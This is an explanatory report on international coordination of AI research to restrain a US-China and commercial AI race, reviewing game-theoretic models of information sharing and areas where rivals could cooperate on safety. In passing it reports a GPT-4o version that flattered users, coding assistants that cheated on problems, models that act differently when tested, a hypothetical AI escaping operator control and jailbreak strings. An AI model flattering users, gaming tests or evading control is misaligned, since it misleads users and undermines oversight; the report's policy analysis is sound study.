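# International coordination of AI research: sharing information and publishing responsibly to restrain an arms race

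## What would be coordinated, and between whom

An AI arms race is a competition in which states or companies sacrifice safety for speed because each fears that a rival will get ahead. The term comes from the military build-ups of the last century, but today's competitors mostly build frontier models rather than weapons. These are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a bank, a laboratory or an army can use them. One proposed remedy is an international body that would help rivals coordinate research, share information and agree on what to publish, when and to whom. Judging this proposal requires knowing who is competing with whom and what they would share.

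### Military, national and commercial races

People use the word "race" loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition of it, and its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Distinguishing three is enough for most purposes. Armed forces compete to build AI into weapons, intelligence work and command. Governments compete for a national lead in the technology, and for the growth and foreign influence they expect from it. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, which mostly means having the best model at the moment.

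Ordinary competition of this kind becomes an arms race when someone skips a precaution for fear of falling behind. Some of the clearest examples are commercial. Brundage, a policy researcher who wrote one of the collection's chapters, compared how long companies let outsiders test a model before release. By 2025 they allowed between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier some had held models back for many months. He grants that more practised testers could explain part of the change, but better practice should also mean fewer known faults at launch. As evidence against this, he cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding assistants that cheated on the problems they were given. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right, in their own safety policies, to relax safeguards if others did.

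Money and shared arguments link the three races. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, defence and technology companies cited China's progress to argue for a larger military role for AI. The Defense Department's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and its chief executive has warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Companies made much the same argument against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

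Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. He thinks the sacrifice is not worth making, because the lead does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The belief also keeps the commercial race going. The usual way to stop companies from cutting corners is a rule that binds all of them, so that none loses by being careful. But once a government counts its companies' lead as its own, it sees such a rule as helping the foreign rival, and the companies keep racing each other without it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a national race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less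 time to decide in a crisis.

### Whether the United States and China are in one race

Leading US officials see AI as a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the line "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the edge to China a national security threat. Later that month the US and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talk of winning continued.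 In November, the site menu above the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about a Trump interview in Shenzhen, listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's new name for AI.

Rendall and colleagues think it is wrong, or at least premature, to say that China and the United States are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most mental work, and superintelligence is the far more capable system that might follow it. Rendall and colleagues would expect a race to build either to look something like the nuclear arms race, but they do not see the same secrecy or controls on technology. China's leaders do not talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The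 United States does not always act as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 go to China under certain conditions.

Chinese policy documents give this view some support. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's broadest AI blueprint, focuses on spreading AI through industry and, according to Transformer, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Spending also differs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion in a single year. Zhipu AI,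 a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total. Low spending is weak evidence about intentions, though, because Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research goals; a state-backed AGI institute that opened in Beijing in 2020; and Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. On this account, the focus on industry supports the pursuit of AGI, because wide use of AI pays for frontier research and makes it politically safe.

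Much of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and need not mean a machine that decides the balance of power. Xi was speaking of AI as a whole, and the passages that Jamestown quotes from the AI+ document concern scientific models and software agents. So there is strong evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but only weak evidence that it is racing towards superintelligence. The sceptics' case is weakened, though, because a good part of it comes from one circle of researchers around Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. He co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for the claim that Americans created the race narrative.

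Ó hÉigeartaigh states his conclusion in his title, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. If he is right, much of the coordination that matters would be between companies under a single government, which could in principle simply regulate them. International coordination would still matter, because that government gives China as its reason for not regulating them. A race of the kind defined above also requires fear rather than a shared goal, and fear can spread from one side to the other. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

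### What a rival can learn

"Sharing information" can mean anything from issuing a press release to providing a copy of the model. The table lists the kinds of sharing from least to most revealing.

| Kind of information | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|
| That a result is possible | Confidence to spend money on the same goal, but no method |
| Evaluation scores | A measure of how far ahead or behind it stands, and at which tasks |
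| Incident reports | Knowledge of how a system failed, and sometimes of what it can do |
| Safety methods | Ways to test or restrain its own models |
| Algorithmic insights | More capability from the same computing power |
| Training details | The recipe: data, settings, the size of the run, dead ends to skip |
| Weights | The finished model |

Even the information in the top row is useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works in much the same way. Nobody can say how much knowing that o1 existed helped DeepSeek's researchers, but it at least showed them that the approach could work.

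An algorithmic insight is a method or idea that gives more capability for the same computing power. It may fit in a paragraph, and nobody can take it back once it is out. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run, which would undo any agreement that relied on counting chips. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and secrecy elsewhere achieves less when these open-weight models are close behind the closed ones.

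The order is rough, since a detailed incident report may give away more than a vague paper on safety methods. Rivals also sometimes take information they weren't offered. Brundage judges that frontier companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal it, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

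Rivals could reassure one another by sharing only the items near the top of the table. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that states blunder into crises mainly because they cannot tell what the other side has. The openness she envisions includes published evaluations, the approximate scale of training and some disclosures about models, but keeps the design and training data private.

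### Capability research and safety research

Many proposals for sharing would have countries pool their safety research and keep their capability research at home. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, for example by training a model to write better software. Safety research measures, prevents or limits harm from AI systems, for example by working out whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is testing it.

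Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work, because a system that does what people want is both safer and more useful. An engineer who stops a coding assistant from faking its solutions removes a form of deception and also builds a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings are used to train it, began largely as safety research. Companies then used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted. A good test of a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for anyone trying to improve that skill. The White House put "interpretability, control, and robustness", three common topics in safety research, under the heading "Accelerate AI Innovation" in its plan.

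### Three jobs, and the conflict in all of them

A coordinating body could take on three different jobs, and a government might welcome one of them and refuse the others.

- **Coordinating research** means agreeing who works on what, or doing the work together. The AI safety institutes of two countries, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, could split a set of experiments on detecting deception and then check each other's results.
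- **Sharing information** means passing on something already known. One government might warn another, over an agreed incident channel, that an AI system has escaped its operators' control.
- **Setting publication norms** means agreeing on what researchers publish, in what detail, when and to whom. A laboratory that finds a way around a model's safeguards might tell the affected developers at once and the public 90 days later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

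Several kinds of institution could coordinate this, such as a treaty body, a group of companies or something like the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

Sharing is difficult to coordinate because one disclosure has several effects at once. Suppose a company discovers that a short string of odd text makes its model, and other companies' models, ignore their safety training. If it tells a foreign rival, the rival can protect its own systems and has some reason to trust the company next time. But until the fix is ready, the rival also knows how to attack the company's customers. If the company publishes the string, anyone can use it against models whose developers have been slow to fix them. This makes the finding an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. If the company also explains the fix, competitors get for free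 a defence that it paid to develop, and perhaps learn something about how it trains its models.

Rendall and colleagues are hopeful that states would share ways to keep control of a superintelligence, because no state gains if a rival loses control of one. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This protected Americans by making an enemy's arsenal safer. Kreps is warier about openness in general. Code is easy to hide or disclose selectively, so a state that shares its work openly may lose ground to a rival that reveals only what it chooses.

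## Working out whether sharing would slow the race or speed it up

Whether sharing helps depends on how a rival reacts to what it learns. A government that discovers it is far behind might give up, or it might drop its precautions to catch up. Researchers can't test this on real superpowers, so they use game theory, which works out what each player would do if it chose its best reply to the others. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The models lead to different conclusions about sharing, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about luck, hostility and time.

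### What rivals do when they know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

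Suppose two teams compete and neither knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), and if that value exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With μ = 3 and the same e, they choose full safety and the risk is zero.

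Now suppose both teams can see both capabilities. The laggard can win only by setting its safety below the leader's safety, s, by more than the lead, so winning is worth at most s − lead to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it, which is s = lead/e, again capped at 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's project has an 80% chance of disaster. With μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is about 67%. With μ = 3, the average risk is about 30%.

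Openness is harmful here because it lets the trailing team learn exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. A team without this information gets only a slightly better chance of winning from each reduction in safety. When two teams are close and both know it, a small reduction decides the race, so the leader reduces safety first to stay ahead.

Not knowing even one's own capability is a much stranger condition than secrecy, though. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 on the ground that nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers know more now. The paper also solves the more realistic case in which each team knows only its own capability, and its formulas for two teams give these average risks of disaster:

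| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A coordinating body could move rivals from the middle column to the right-hand one by getting them to publish their capabilities, but it could not stop a company from knowing what its own models can do. Publishing capabilities makes no difference to the risk in the top row, doubles it where skill counts for more, and lowers it in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. If sharing halved enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 67% to 42% with μ = 1 and hardly change with μ = 3, from 15% to 16%. The paper is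 therefore a weaker argument for secrecy than its headline result suggests.

### How much is left to luck

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but gives the weaker state a chance of winning. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 88% of the time if m is 20.

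Revealing capabilities then has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut their precautions to win. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the race is safer when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each state knows only its own, provided m is below 6. Above 6, openness is more dangerous. In a near tie, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by an amount proportional to m, so the temptation shrinks quickly as luck matters more. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut precautions because they fear they are behind, and more luck does less to restrain them.

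Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. An honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented that rush. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, sped up a race by revealing that it was close. President Eisenhower had been content to go slowly, but after the launch he gave the American satellite programme priority. These cases hardly test the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it. They also count South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme as a close race that secrecy kept calm, which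 is a poor fit because South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

Their account of timing is more useful. It holds that a race becomes more decisive as it goes on, so rivals should be open about their capabilities early and more guarded near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their main results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily and took more risks.

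In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, and Abiri reported a gap of only two percent between American and Chinese systems. If both sides now believe they know what it takes to win, this is about the worst time to publish exactly who is ahead.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

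If a race is decided in a single move, neither side can enforce the other's promises. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), instead models a race over many periods, so that each side can punish the other for cheating. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear technology and checks that they are not making bombs.

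In each period a country can pay for research, which may produce an advance in ordinary AI but may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. Any advance at the frontier has some chance of being the last step to "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. A country that is ahead can share some of its knowledge.

Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. While the pact holds, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for it. There are also fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

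No court enforces the pact, so it lasts only while both sides prefer it to racing, which depends on the size of the gap between them. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, since it could easily win. A leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing, since it will probably win anyway. The pact holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. When those advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out.

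Higher stakes can help the pact hold. If the harm from losing in that example falls from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give anything up to avoid one.

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to race, but payments often fail where sharing works. While the leader pays, it pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the beginning, so they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. The difference matters most when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, though in some other cases only payment works.

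Stafford and Trager also model cases where one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that could research in secret still has reasons not to, because the research costs money, an accident would expose it, and the laggard already gets the leader's older discoveries free. If the laggard cannot tell when the leader has discovered something, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals. The pact holds in either case for some parameter values, so it does not always need perfect monitoring.

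The harder problem is that the laggard has to give up the race to build transformative AI. Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civil nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and only nine have. But the United States and the Soviet Union offered this bargain to other countries, never to each other, and many of the countries that accepted were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Some studies the paper cites also found that countries receiving civil nuclear help became more likely to seek the bomb. A similar pact could plausibly keep a third country out of the AI race. It is much harder to imagine China accepting that the United States will have transformative AI in return for last year's discoveries, or the reverse.

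### Safer technology and bolder use

In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found cases where sharing safety research makes a disaster more likely. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy it at full power, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Full power gives the best chance of winning and the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

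In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If deployment at full power carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both go to full power if they draw level. Below 17%, both use full power from the start. A research result that cut the risk of each full-power deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more chances with something once it seems safer. Once the technology is safe enough that states would use it at full power anyway, further improvements do lower the overall risk.

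Hostile states reach that point sooner, because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. Oddly, this means a small safety improvement is more likely to do good if a bitter rival has it than if a mild one does. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they make a powerful technology much safer, or work on making the weaker version safe so that states choose it instead.

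It is doubtful that this matters much for frontier models. Brundage found that companies already release their strongest models after a few days or weeks of outside testing. For most commercial uses, then, better safety no longer seems likely to make them bolder. The warning applies more to things that states still hesitate to deploy, such as fully autonomous weapons, the example Stafford and colleagues give.

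In their model, a closer race can be safer, contrary to the usual fear. When enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it. Helping the laggard catch up would then lower the risk, because it could get the same performance from technology it understands better and would become more careful. But if enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have a chance, the same help would bring a new competitor into the race and raise the risk.

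### What a safety warning gives away

A warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that somebody has built a model with that capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI expanded its own access programme for trusted security workers soon afterwards. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. Mathematics provides better evidence that companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

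In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof of a danger and can publish it or keep quiet. A rival can see the warning but not how advanced the laboratory is, and the rival will speed up if it thinks the laboratory is probably well ahead. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it treats each warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead than it otherwise would.

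Here is how Ding's formula works with made-up numbers. Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced, and that a rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory is above 40%. Being chased does 2 units of harm to an advanced laboratory and 1 to any other, and a warning is worth 1.4 to the laboratory that sends it, before subtracting the cost of preparing it. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government adds a reward that raises the value of a warning to 2.1, there are 50% more warnings and the rival speeds up after three quarters of them, so it speeds up more than twice as often. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40%, so an official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of laboratory sent them would notice nothing wrong.

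Ding finds two ways to limit the damage. Adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience makes a rival much less likely to speed up after each public warning. If a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings also reduce the overall accident risk, even though some provoke a rival, because otherwise the laboratory would not find reporting worthwhile. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, so a government should be careful about paying for reports.

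### When restraint is in a state's own interest

People who say "if we don't build it, then they will" are describing a prisoner's dilemma, as the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In that case, learning about a rival's plans would not change either side's best choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the usual payoffs are wrong. The table shows one side's payoff in each case, before and after the paper's changes. Only the order of the numbers matters.

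| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff when both sides race because a race makes war and loss of control more likely and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because rivals can steal the winner's model weights, copy its methods or sabotage its data centres, so the winner may not get to dominate anyone.

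Racing is then no longer strictly better in every case, but on these numbers it is never worse. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that was unsure of its rival would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that cooperation would bring further benefits, and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Even a small extra benefit from cooperation would make holding back the better choice when the rival also holds back.

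That would turn the race into what Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Information can change behaviour in a trust dilemma, because evidence that one side is holding back gives the other a good reason to do the same.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to look before two states paused work on superintelligence. They assume that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. They consider two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If the states judge the harm from a catastrophe to be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race. If they judge it to be more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses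 even if the other races. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Evidence about what a rival is doing is most useful in this middle range.

A clear lead makes a joint pause harder to reach. If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the paper's scale, the trailing state will keep racing when the leader pauses, unless the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 3.6.

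Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND reached a similar result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, countries are likely to accelerate while the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they perceive, and cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks are larger. The researchers think coordination requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country knows the dangers and knows that the other knows them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cooperation is possible after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

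*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more pessimistic model, in which a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any pause then reduces a country's security, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the possibility of disaster. A government that cares only about its relative position will race by definition. In the models that allow for cooperation, governments also care whether they survive.

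### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models have two players, while the real race has two leading governments and a larger number of companies. More competitors usually increase the risk. With μ = 3 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give two teams a 15% risk when each team knows only its own capability and 30% when everyone knows everything. For five teams, the figures are 50% and 54%, so publishing capabilities adds much less to the danger in a crowded race. A country isn't a single player either, since a party facing an election may prefer a quick success to the country's long-term interest, as Roussel and colleagues point out.

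The models also tend to have a single prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. Restraint becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. When the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the cost at which the evenly matched states in Roussel's example could agree to pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore produce some of the restraint that people expect from sharing research. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser also goes on to test the technology, each side takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less.

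Nobody knows the risk, though most of the models require a number for it. Roussel's 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Assuming a 5% risk instead raises the threshold for a joint pause in the same formula from 1.6 to 2.9. Two governments with different estimates could therefore believe they were playing different games in the same race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the speed at which players learn to make AI safe as fixed and equal for both. Joint safety research would aim to change that speed, so a model of this kind cannot show whether the research would be worthwhile.

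The weakest assumption may be that disclosures are honest. In the models of open capabilities, everyone sees the truth, but false claims can also affect a race, as Khrushchev's claims about his missiles did. Ding assumes that a laboratory can withhold information but not lie. That assumption suits a software flaw that others can confirm better than it suits a government's account of its own progress. Even a true statement about capability may not address what worries a rival. In the game in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state worries about what its rival would do with a decisive advantage, and it would learn little about that from the rival's evaluation scores.

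### What to share, with whom and when

The case for sharing is strongest for evidence of danger. Such evidence can lead rivals who would otherwise race regardless to consider holding back, and it works better when each side knows that the other has seen it. Ding's results suggest sending it first through a confidential channel to people who can act on it, while revealing as little as possible about how advanced the sender is. Signs that a rival is holding back are also worth sharing if someone can check them.

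The case for sharing safety methods is strongest when they make a large difference, or when the rival is going to deploy its system anyway. If nobody yet dares to use a weapon, it is better to withhold a partial fix for it until the fix is more reliable.

Exact rankings of who is ahead are more dangerous, especially in a close and hostile race where both sides think they know how to win. But they can ease tensions if they show a wide gap or correct an exaggerated fear, so a body that collected capability scores would need to decide case by case whether to release them. Algorithmic insights could be part of a bargain for restraint, but even in Stafford and Trager's pact the leader shares older discoveries and keeps the newest. Giving insights away with nothing in return may help a desperate laggard act more safely, or it may turn a hopeless one into a serious competitor.

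Since a single document often holds several of these kinds of information, someone would have to separate them before sending it.

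## Sorting research by what rivals can safely share

Government rules for scientists who work with colleagues in rival countries mostly concern people and institutions. A university may have to look up a foreign partner on sanctions lists, ask about military links and consult a list of controlled exports. These checks don't help it decide whether a study of how models deceive people is safer to share than a study of how they write software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes four tests of the research itself. Such tests would often be useful, since American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries.

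### Four risks to check

The most obvious worry is that cooperation will advance dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues split this worry into two, because a government may object to cooperation on either ground alone.

**Advancing the global frontier.** A joint project might raise the highest level of AI capability in the world. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. That was ordinary capability research, but a safety project could have a similar side effect. A country that wanted such gains for itself would not want to share the work, and one that thought nobody should have them might not do the research at all, even alone.

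**Helping a rival catch up.** If a leading laboratory teaches a rival a method that the leader has already used for a year, the gap between them narrows even though the global frontier does not advance. In a joint project, the rival may gain from the results or from the knowledge and computing power its partner provides.

**Exposing other secrets.** Some safety research involves sensitive information about things other than AI. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak, which few governments would tell a rival.

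**Cooperation can give a rival openings to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly written software, or use a shared computing centre for something other than the agreed research.

A good result on one test cannot make up for a bad result on another. A study of attacks on the power grid could be unsafe to share even if it did not advance anyone's AI capabilities.

### How the main areas of research compare

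Bucknall and colleagues applied the tests to four areas where people have proposed or begun cooperation. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what models can do and how they behave.

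| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

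Rivals can share verification research relatively safely because verification confirms what someone has already claimed. Checking a company's claim that it trained its model on a particular dataset gives only a yes or a no, whereas working out what data it used would reveal something new. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country below may inspect the aircraft before it takes off.

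Developing these tools together also makes each side more likely to trust them, because it helped to design them. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking a treaty. The remaining dangers are that inspectors in a data centre will see its security arrangements, and that a partner will build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

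Protocols score best, mainly because they record what everyone already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to judge a company's safety policy, without either learning anything new about the other's models. Leading Chinese developers have already signed voluntary safety commitments at home, much as Western companies have. Siddiqui and Richardson (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and found shared concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. The main risk is political, since states and companies have used international standards to favour their own products.

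Evaluations are harder to share because measuring a dangerous skill well means getting the model to show it, and the methods for doing that can also make models more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Tests of biological or cyber skills can also contain specialist knowledge. A test of whether a model makes up facts has neither problem.

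These ratings are rough because they rest on the researchers' own judgement, not a measured scale, and each covers a wide range of work. The infrastructure category, for example, includes both a large computing centre, which a partner could misuse, and free testing software that anyone can already download. Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to measure the benefits. Protocols are safe partly because partners exchange very little, so a body that looked only for the lowest risk could spend years agreeing on definitions.

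### What researchers and companies agreed in Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities comes closer to addressing what is worth sharing. It grew out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group on the Chinese side. Several government safety institutes also took part.

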